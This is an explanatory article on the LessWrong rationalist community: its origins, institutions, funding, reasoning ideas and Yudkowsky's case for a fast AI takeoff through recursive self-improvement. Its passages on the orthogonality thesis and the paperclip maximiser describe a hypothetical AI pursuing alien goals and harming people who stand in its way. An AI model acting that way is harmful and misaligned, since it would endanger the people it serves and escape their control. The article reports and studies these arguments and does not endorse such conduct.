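# The LessWrong community on AI takeoff, self-improvement and immortality

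## What is LessWrong, and where did it come from?

LessWrong is an internet forum and group blog about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded it in 2009, and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now owns and runs it. The people who write there and on related blogs call themselves rationalists. Outsiders know them mostly for two ideas, which members themselves dispute: that an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass humans, and that death is a problem people might solve.

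Anyone can read LessWrong, but writing on it requires an account. Members publish posts and comment on them, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to the author's karma, a running score of their standing. Under the early rules, a vote on a post in the main area was worth ten points and a vote on a comment was worth one. Members needed 20 points to post in the main area and 2 to post in the discussion area, where people put half-finished ideas. Today votes from high-karma members count for more, and moderators screen newcomers' submissions. Most users who answer the forum's surveys have technical training, and nearly half live in the United States.

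According to the team's welcome page, the purpose of LessWrong is holding true beliefs and being effective at one's goals. Members have written about history, nutrition, game theory and hundreds of other subjects in that spirit. But the page also says that AI has a special place on the forum, and that the people who maintain it do so mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well.

### The terms members use

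Much of LessWrong's vocabulary is older than the forum. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines might become clever enough to improve their own intelligence. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass people. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", and later authors called it the technological singularity, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

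The *Singularity* is a future point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee, though groups differ on the details. An *intelligence explosion* is one way this could happen. AI ability would rise at a runaway pace through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. The result would be a *superintelligence*, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

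*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Members call it fast or hard if it takes hours to months, and slow or soft if it takes years or longer. "Foom" is forum slang for a fast takeoff by a single AI system. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In the early years, Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI that is safe and benevolent. Failing to align AI is the forum's leading example of an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

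The remaining terms concern bodies and lifespans. *Transhumanism* is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits, including limits on lifespan. *Cryonics* is preserving a person's body or brain after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. *Whole brain emulation*, or uploading, would mean running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer.

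### From the Extropians to SL4

These ideas were already circulating online in the 1990s. The Extropians, a transhumanist group, had a mailing list where people discussed nanotechnology, cryonics and thinking machines. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member remembers him arguing on the Extropians list that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know.

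Yudkowsky devised the shock levels himself. In a message to the Extropians list, he explained that the scale was supposed to measure what a person could accept calmly, not what they had heard of. Somebody at level 2 could contemplate galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids still impressed them. He also admitted that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them instead, and that he ought to revise the document. In *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute offered a rough test, which was that you have probably found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky.

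Yudkowsky named a new mailing list, SL4, after level 4, the level of superintelligence and the Singularity. It was for people who could discuss such things without first having to get over the shock. The forum's wiki and *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement (Kleske, 2026), date the list to 2001, but Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message in its archive to 6 February 2000.

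In July of that year Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original purpose, as Yudkowsky (1999) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity*, was to reach the Singularity, and the plan included starting an AI industry. After the founding, he added a note calling much of the document obsolete. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

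### Why a man worried about AI started a site on reasoning

The main question on SL4 was whether an AI with general, human-like abilities would be safe by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous by default, and he wanted collaborators to help make one friendly, but he found few. According to the history on LessWrong's wiki, he was frequently annoyed and disappointed that the people he argued with could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The memoirist remembers failing at basic Bayesian reasoning in one exchange, which frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to the theorem.

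The teaching failed, and Yudkowsky mostly stopped posting on SL4 to do the research himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills first, build a culture that could keep teaching them without him, and draw future AI safety researchers from it, though this route was longer. In the essay *Rationality*, he writes that after years of bogging down he "threw up [his] hands and explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists".

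This is the founder's own account, and it is flattering to him because the obstacle is everyone else's thinking. But I know of no competing account in which he wanted a general self-improvement site and AI became a topic later. The order of events also fits his version, since SL4 and the institute came years before the essays on reasoning.

The plan was also meant to recruit supporters, which Yudkowsky called a "not-so-hidden agenda". He argued in the same essay that many causes need slightly more rationality than usual from a supporter or even a sympathetic bystander, and that his institute was an unusually extreme case. People who learn to follow unfamiliar arguments to odd conclusions are more likely to support an institute whose own conclusion is odd. This doesn't necessarily make the reasoning lessons bad, but it does mean that AI was among the reasons for the forum from the beginning,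 even when most of the writing there was about other things.

### Overcoming Bias and the launch

The lessons began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Robin Hanson, an economist and another veteran of the mailing lists, started in November 2006. Its subject was how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality in spite of overconfidence and wishful thinking. The early contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Yudkowsky did most of the writing. Yudkowsky posted essays almost daily, and these became the Sequences, the forum's founding texts on reasoning, science and AI. *Rat Traps*, a magazine essay in Asterisk, traces all rationalist blogging to the comments section of Overcoming Bias. Late in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky also held a long public debate there on whether AI would "go foom", meaning improve itself very rapidly.

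By then the topics had drifted, and Yudkowsky wanted a site where readers could write posts too. Sources disagree on whether LessWrong opened in February or March 2009 because it opened in two stages. According to Rice's timeline, a test version went live on 26 February without any of the old posts, and only administrators could post. Ordinary members could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky's essays were moved to the new site as its initial content, some SL4 subscribers joined, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

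Fan fiction then brought many readers to LessWrong. From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through the story. MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, and four named the story.

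### Peak, dispersal and relaunch

According to the wiki, activity first peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013 many of the core members stopped posting. Some had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they could see each other in person. Others had jobs in the organisations the forum had helped to create. MIRI had enough supporters by then for Yudkowsky to go back to research. The best writers found that they preferred to have their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject was allowed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most popular authors on the site, started Slate Star Codex in February 2013, and a good part of the readership went with him.

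The forum's karma system made things worse. It works only if people vote on what they have read, but in 2014 members began to complain that someone was downvoting everything certain users had ever written. The moderators banned the culprit in July, and by December he had apparently returned under another name. In December 2016 the administrators temporarily disabled all downvoting.

*A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes a steady decline through 2015 and 2016 that led some people to declare the site dead, while the wiki places the low point in 2016 and 2017. The memoir describes link posts and "a few people trying to keep the lights on" from this period. But it also describes the dispersal as good for the community, because members could no longer rely on the founder and had to organise themselves, first in local groups and later online.

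An effort to revive LessWrong began in 2016. In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over the administration, rebuilt the site on new code and opened LessWrong 2.0 as a public beta on 20 September. The site also had full-time developers for the first time, after relying on volunteers working in their spare time, and Bloom considers this change as important as the new software. Activity recovered. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure because it was by then doing a lot besides running a forum.

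After 2020, LessWrong shifted towards AI. Systems that could write and program were arriving, and people who wanted to discuss where this was heading found that LessWrong had been doing so for a decade. A moderator wrote a guide for new users because many more people were finding the site, and it directs anyone who came out of interest in AI to a separate section. The welcome page explains how to filter for more or fewer AI posts.

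### The institutions around the forum

MIRI is the oldest of the organisations around the forum and the closest to Yudkowsky's views. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave it $500,000 in 2016 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". In recent years MIRI has put much of its effort into persuading the public. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the *New York Times* bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

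The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of a summer camp in 2011 and took its name the following year. It developed rationality techniques and taught them at in-person workshops. Open Philanthropy gave it just over $1 million in 2016. CFAR was also the legal home of Habryka's team for years. When he raised money for a separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, the appeal cited the team's work under CFAR as the best predictor of what the new organisation would do.

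The AI Alignment Forum, which the team launched in 2018, is a sister site for technical research that shares LessWrong's software and many of its posts. Habryka estimates that before it existed, a newcomer relying on public material either could not get into the field or needed more than 200 hours to do so. Much of what researchers knew passed between them in conversation. He thinks the time needed had fallen to 20 or 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave more measured praise in 2020, crediting the site with raising the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

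### The path into laboratories and governments

Kleske says that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all trace their "intellectual DNA" to this subculture. Habryka says that ideas from LessWrong clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five leading AI companies he lists (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). Kleske writes as a critic and Habryka was asking for donations, so each has a reason to make the influence look large, and individual careers are more reliable evidence of it.

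Paul Christiano, one of the forum's best-known writers on alignment, led OpenAI's language model alignment team and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo first came across the idea of existential risk on LessWrong. As a philosophy student, he tested his ideas on the relaunched site because readers commented within days, while academic journals took years. He later worked at OpenAI, and after leaving he led the small team that wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a takeoff.

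*AI 2027*, which the US vice president read, is probably the clearest case of work by people around the forum reaching the top of a government. Lightcone designed and built its website, which went up in April 2025 and drew more than nine million views that year. Habryka claims about 30% of the credit for its reach and gives the rest to the authors. He also thinks its forecast dates were too early.

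A smaller example from research is the "logit lens", a method for seeing what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. It first appeared in a LessWrong post by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist. David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of such models, has used the post to introduce students to his field.

Matt Clifford helped prepare the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and travelled to China for it. He was struck by how closely the risks people there wanted to discuss resembled those in a typical LessWrong post. He said he did not know how much of this was cause and effect, and his caution seems right to me. Two groups thinking about the same technology may well arrive at some of the same worries, and people in Beijing and Berkeley had also been meeting informally for some time.

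The closest thing to a measure of the forum's influence is a 2023 survey by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It asked about 350 people whose work on global catastrophic risks it considered promising what had mattered most in bringing them to that work or helping them do it. About 45 put Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences, about 40 put the rest of LessWrong there, and about 125 put 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The forum was therefore a substantial route into the field, but far from the only one. Because Open Philanthropy had picked people whose work it already liked, the survey could hardly detect anyone whom the forum had put off the subject, or any harm the ideas had done.

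### Traffic and money

LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025, according to its owner's figures. It had 4.2 million users, almost twice as many as the year before, and 22 million page views. That is about 60,000 views a day, roughly four times the old peak, though the two figures may have been counted differently. Members published 748 posts in November 2025. About 212 of those came from writers at Inkhaven, a month-long residency that required participants to publish every day, so an ordinary month has fewer posts.

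Chatbots recommend the site to their users and also help write many of the submissions that moderators reject. New submissions more than tripled during 2025, and many of them broke the policy on AI-written text. In the welcome page's comments, one newcomer asked where to post a theory of consciousness he had developed in conversation with AI systems. A moderator told him the site would not accept it from a new user because there was too much on that topic and the good submissions were too hard to sort out.

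The forum earns almost nothing. Habryka once worked out that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million. It depends on donations, and most of its large institutional donors have gone. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer funds Lightcone. Another donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators tried to recover about $5 million it had given. Lightcone settled with the help of $1.7 million from the circle of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is also behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone is repaying part of that by forgoing half of what the fund would otherwise give it.

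Donations covered $3.1 million of spending in 2025. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects. Another $400,000 covered the shortfall at Lighthaven, the Berkeley conference campus that Lightcone rents out for events, and $1 million paid a year's overdue interest on the campus mortgage. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026. Habryka warned that if it raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to shut the organisation down, sell Lighthaven and find a safe place for the forum's archive. The running total on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page stood at $1,457,155, slightly above that minimum.

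He also saw a possible rescue in donations from Anthropic employees, many of whom care about existential risk. Some of them would become very rich if the company sold shares to the public. In late 2025 he put the chance of that happening in 2026 at about 35%, and he expected Anthropic to buy back a large amount of stock that year even if it didn't. He acknowledged that this was awkward, because Lightcone takes a fairly adversarial stance towards the AI companies whose staff may end up paying for it.

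## What ideas about reasoning do its members share?

LessWrong's arguments about AI and death rest on a few ideas about how to form beliefs and make choices. Yudkowsky took most of them from probability theory, psychology and economics, and restated them in the Sequences.

### Belief as probability

Members try to assign each belief a degree of confidence, such as 70%, and to adjust the number as evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment. Yudkowsky's guide to it, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, starts with a medical problem. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

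It helps to picture 10,000 women. One hundred have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real, or 7.8%. The theorem does the same sum with probabilities (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

According to Yudkowsky, only about 15% of doctors get this problem right, and most answer between 70% and 80%. They look at how well the test detects cancer and forget how rare the cancer is. When researchers stated the problem using counts of women, 46% of doctors solved it.

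The 1% is the *prior*, the probability before the test. A positive result is 8.3 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without, so it multiplies the odds that she has cancer by 8.3. If only one woman in a million had the disease, the same result would raise a woman's chance of having it to about one in 120,000, so she could safely assume she was well.

So the answer depends heavily on the prior. Yudkowsky says that priors can be right or wrong, and that people can check them against reality. For breast cancer, they can study how common the disease is. Nobody can run such a study on whether the first superintelligence will be hostile, or whether doctors will ever revive a frozen brain. Two members can apply the theorem correctly to these questions and still disagree enormously because they started from different priors.

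### The map, the territory and paying rent

Members call a person's beliefs the "map" and the world the "territory", after a saying of the Polish-American scholar Alfred Korzybski. If a coin has landed under your hand, it is already heads or tails, and the 50% chance you give to heads is part of your map. In the same way, if something seems mysterious, that reflects only your own ignorance of it.

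A good belief lets you predict what you will observe. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* with the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes because the air vibrates, and another says no because nobody hears anything. Both expect a sound recorder left beside the tree to pick up the same thing, so they disagree only about the meaning of "sound".

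Yudkowsky accepts beliefs about invisible things if they help predict what you will observe. Suppose you drop a bowling ball from a building 120 metres tall when a clock's second hand is at 12. You can't see gravity, but if you know its strength and the building's height, you can predict that you will hear the crash when the hand reaches 1. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought caused fire, failed this test because they could use it to explain any fire afterwards but not to predict anything in advance. Yudkowsky advises people to ask what a belief rules out, and to "evict" it if it rules out nothing.

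This standard is awkward for the forum's largest claim, that AI will one day overtake humans in a matter of weeks, because that forecast rules out very little that could happen before then. Anyone who holds it has to work out what it implies about the years before, which members have argued about a good deal.

### Shut up and multiply

Members choose between gambles by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky's slogan for this is "shut up and multiply". In *Feeling Moral*, a 2015 revision of a 2008 essay, he offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people take the 400, but the gamble saves 450 lives on average, and he thinks refusing it is foolish.

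He then describes the same choice differently. Either 100 people certainly die, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. Most people now choose the gamble. Since only the wording has changed, he concludes that feeling comfortable with a plan is a poor guide when lives are at stake.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarises a more formal argument in *The Bayesian mindset*. Various theorems show that people either choose as if they were maximising expected value or choose in some inconsistent or self-defeating way. For example, they might pick A over B, but switch to B once someone also offers C. The theorems do not determine what people should value, so Yudkowsky's calculation needs the extra assumption that every life saved counts as much as the one before. As a commenter on the original essay pointed out, that assumption looks much weaker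 if the 500 are the last people on Earth.

Multiplying is meant to correct *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to ignore how big a problem is. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups heard that 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds were at risk, and offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and pay according to how that picture makes them feel.

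Exxon paid for the bird study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and had a reason to want such surveys to look unreliable, but other researchers have found similar results. In one study, the stated risk of death from drinking water rose 600-fold, while the amount people would pay to avoid it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. How much people should offer is less clear. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds doesn't have to offer $8 million to save 200 million, because people have limited money and other uses for it.

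Yudkowsky takes the principle much further. If a hiccup is even slightly bad, he argues, then some number of hiccups is worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. In an earlier version, he judged that an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye was worse than one person being tortured for fifty years. Many members rejected this. One commenter compared it to asking how many biscuits equal a steak, and then accusing anyone who says "no number" of scope insensitivity. The forum's wiki entry, *Shut Up and Multiply*, calls the case contentious and advises people who are unsure to "do the math, then go with your gut".

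### Intelligence as optimisation

In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote several essays defining intelligence as a kind of *optimisation*, the power to steer the future towards outcomes one prefers. If you play chess against Garry Kasparov, you can predict that he will win even though you can't predict his moves, since you would have to be as good as he is to do that.

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure this power. He would rank all possible outcomes from best to worst by the optimiser's preferences, then work out what fraction are at least as good as the one it achieved. Each halving of that fraction counts as one bit. If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good or better, the optimiser has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1 to 1/1,024. To count as intelligent, an optimiser must also work across many domains and use its resources efficiently. Bees build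 hives and beavers build dams, but humans can learn to build both. Natural selection produces remarkable designs but takes millions of years. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because an AI could also apply this power to its own design.

The definition does not depend on which outcomes are ranked first. A chess program with its ranking reversed would work just as skilfully to lose. The forum's standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand people well and predict their objections without caring about either. It would not need to hate people to harm them, since they would be in the way or made of useful material. Bostrom later gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

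Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI human values would be difficult because no short formula captures them. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the Sequences, describes a chapter on failed attempts to find one. Leaving out a single value could ruin the result. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the one best experience and repeat it forever.

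This argument shows that a very capable mind could have alien goals, but not how likely that is for the AI systems people build. When Yudkowsky wrote, he expected programmers to specify an AI's goals directly, whereas current models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Members disagree about how much this reduces the chance of alien goals.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to multiplying came from Yudkowsky himself. In *Pascal's Mugging*, posted in October 2007, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people unless you give him five dollars. Suppose you give his story a chance of one in 10^100 (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and he threatens 10^200 people. Refusing then leads to 10^100 deaths on average, so by this reasoning you should hand over the money.

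Assigning the mugger's claim a smaller probability doesn't help, because he can always name a bigger number. A standard way to set priors halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, but some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, takes only one more arrow to write, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

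Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value could not dismiss the mugger as a person can, because it would have no common sense separate from its calculations. It might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of affecting 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. He said he had no satisfactory answer and asked his readers for one.

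Some commenters replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two chances cancel out. Others answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and that with numbers this large even the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying. Another commenter argued for a policy of never paying, since otherwise anyone could control you by making up a big enough number.

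The Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* traces another reply to a comment Hanson made two days after the post. In the version members now discuss, a huge number of people can't each hold the fate of all the others. If N lives depend on one person, the chance that you are that person is about one in N, which cancels out the size of the threat. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that with a penalty this severe, you would still disbelieve the mugger after he tore open the sky in front of you. The one-in-N argument also counts against the forum's belief that people alive today will decide the fate of an enormous future.

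Karnofsky answered in 2011 that people should not take such estimates literally. The more extravagant a claim and the weaker its support, the more they should shrink it towards what is normal. Suppose the true effects of actions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims an effect of X with a likely error that is also X. The best estimate is then X/(1 + X²), so a claimed effect of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and a claimed effect of 100 shrinks to 0.01. This works well if extreme effects are as rare as a bell curve implies, but the mugger can dispute that too.

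A third option is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. The loss then stays below the limit, whatever number the mugger names. But near the limit, another million deaths hardly matter, which looks much like the scope insensitivity that members set out to overcome. The problem remains open, and members were still posting about thresholds and limits in October 2025.

Critics often use the term "Pascal's mugging" against the forum's concern with extinction. Yudkowsky rejects this use. He says that he coined the term for what he considered a fallacy, and that nobody should argue for work on existential risk from tiny probabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* likewise says that people misuse the term when they apply it to cases where the stakes are high but the probability isn't small. It compares work on existential risk to voting, where one person's chance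 of changing the result is small but can be explained without magic.

This is a good reply if the danger from AI is substantial, since a 10% chance of catastrophe is nothing like the mugger's threat. But the chance that one donor's $100 prevents the catastrophe may be extremely small, and nobody knows how small. In a comment on *On expected utility, part 2*, a defence of taking such gambles, one reader said that a 1% chance of saving many people appealed to him only once he imagined being sure that it was 1%.

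### How the ideas spread

In 2015 MIRI published the Sequences as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The book is so long that its essay on scope insensitivity starts on page 1,453, according to the reference in *Scope neglect*. People still study it in groups, and one at Lighthaven reached its 41st session in July 2025. In a meetup plan called *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, participants go over the essay, state some of their own beliefs and say exactly what each one leads them to expect.

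*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* teaches the same ideas through a story. Harry gives Hermione a puzzle from psychology in which people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. He and Draco Malfoy investigate whether wizards are growing weaker because they marry non-wizards. They list the possible explanations and work out what each predicts before looking for evidence.

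CFAR's workshops were the most intensive form of teaching. At each one, about 25 people spent four and a half days in a house with the instructors, taking classes and applying techniques to their own problems. In one exercise, they set a timer for five minutes and actually tried to solve something. About 1,900 people attended a programme lasting at least four and a half days, according to *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) by Anna Salamon, who runs the organisation.

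### Does the training work?

The main evidence comes from *2015 Longitudinal Study* by Dan Keys, who worked for CFAR. He surveyed 196 people shortly before they attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, and again about a year later, when 135 of them answered. The changes below are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

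| Outcome | Change after about a year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | +0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | +0.19 | No |
| Income | +0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Almost all of these are self-reported, and there was no control group. Keys followed up with people from the two latest workshops until 88% had replied, and the average gain stayed the same, so missing answers probably don't explain the results. He was less confident about answers that the workshop might have taught people to give, such as saying that they plan for obstacles or that their emotions help them. These answers contribute to the two largest gains in the table.

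The study provides hardly any evidence on whether people reasoned better. Keys tested for four common errors, but he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody answered it twice. That left too few answers to detect three of the errors, so he couldn't tell whether the workshop had reduced them. He tested for the fourth with a puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, but the difference could easily be chance. In the forum's 2012 census the figure was 46%.

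CFAR also ran a small randomised trial in 2012, with 15 people admitted to a workshop and 17 controls. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement a year later, though the trial was so small that only a very large effect would have shown up. Emotional stability and confidence in solving problems did rise, and Keys found both increases again in the larger study. The results suggest that workshops may make people somewhat happier and more organised. There is no good evidence that they make people's beliefs more accurate, which was the aim of the Sequences.

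The workshops may have had a clearer effect on careers. Some guests moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI or helped to found other organisations. Salamon says that most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, and that many of them gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI. She now regrets how this shaped the teaching. She writes that she was frightened about AI the whole time and paid most attention to guests who might work on it or donate.

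CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020 and resumed them in November 2025, charging most people between $2,000 and $5,000. Its announcement, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or ask their psychiatrist first. In the comments, a former employee who had worked there for three years said he would discourage his friends and family from going. He thought the old workshops had caused no such problem for at least 95% of participants, but that some staff had used the remaining participants for their own purposes.

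## Why did Yudkowsky expect a self-improving AI to take off quickly?

Yudkowsky expected that an AI could redesign itself to become better at redesigning itself, something neither evolution nor human civilisation had ever done. In late 2008 he predicted that such an AI would become far smarter than anything else. He thought this would take weeks or hours, rather than the years or decades other people imagined.

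### Good's argument and the seed AI

Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* the single paragraph of a 1965 paper in which I. J. Good made his case for an intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected each machine to design a better one. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

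I. J. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, but in his paragraph he didn't say how much each machine would improve on the last or how long each new design would take. If the second machine were 10% better than the first, the third 1% better than the second, and each later gain a tenth of the one before, the series could continue forever without any machine being 12% better than the first. Yudkowsky's argument is largely an attempt to answer those two questions.

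Good started with a machine that was already smarter than any human, but Yudkowsky thought the process could start with far less. In "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2007), he described a "seed AI", designed to understand, modify and improve itself, that could start well below human level. He later compared a new AI to a baby that would get nowhere if it had to improve itself alone. Its programmers would have to help it until its own improvements were big enough to lead to more.

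The hope of building a self-improving AI was old. Alan Turing had proposed a "child machine" that people could teach, and self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. But attempts to build a machine that would keep improving itself had failed for half a century, and the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy", according to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). Yudkowsky therefore had to explain both why self-improvement would eventually work and why it hadn't worked yet.

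### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky made most of his argument in blog posts from November and December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In a post on 1 December, he sorted the causes of human progress into levels. Natural selection produced the brain. People used their brains to develop ways of finding things out, such as science. Through science they gained knowledge, such as the theory of gravity, which they used to build bridges.

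Some human inventions helped people invent more. Farming, for example, supported more people and let some of them spend their whole lives on one subject. But nobody used these inventions to redesign the brain, which has hardly changed in ten thousand years.

Unlike people, an AI could install improvements in its own mind. When it does, it "improves the thing that does the improving", as Salamon (2011), then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, put it. Writing a chess program would leave the AI otherwise unchanged. But if it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could install the method in itself and do all its later work with a better memory, including its work on the next improvement.

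Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and you spend the money, you will receive $300 over thirty years. If you put each payment into more bonds at the same rate, you will have about $1,745. The interest rate is the same in both cases, so the larger total comes entirely from reinvesting the payments.

He then compared how quickly each level had progressed. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Brains that stayed the same had increased knowledge and technology exponentially, or a little faster. He thought that using the results to improve the brain's own design would change the growth curve completely. Either the improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements, or they would keep accelerating. A slow takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns",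 with gains becoming harder to find at almost the same rate as the AI became better at finding them.

Many people told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself, since we use computers to design better computers. He replied that inventing agriculture is different from rewriting your own source code, and that you have to admit this before you can ask whether the two would have similar results.

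Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff when he had said that nobody could calculate a takeoff's path. He answered with the example of the asteroid Apophis. Astronomers may be unable to predict exactly where it will go, but they can still know that it must pass through a very small region of space to hit the Earth. Similarly, he saw no reason for an AI to improve at a speed that happened to suit humans.

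This works only if nothing holds the AI near human speed. A commenter pointed out that reliance on people would do so, at least at first, because people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and it would depend on the human economy for parts even after that.

### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how a small change could decide whether a process fizzles or explodes. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1.

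Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team slowly pulled out a control rod covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. The radiation repeatedly rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reaction would sustain itself. The radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

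The pile's *k* was 1.0006. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from 24 November 2008, Yudkowsky points out that this is enormously different from 0.9994. If 1,000 neutrons go through 10,000 rounds of splitting, a *k* of 0.9994 leaves two or three, while a *k* of 1.0006 produces about 400,000.

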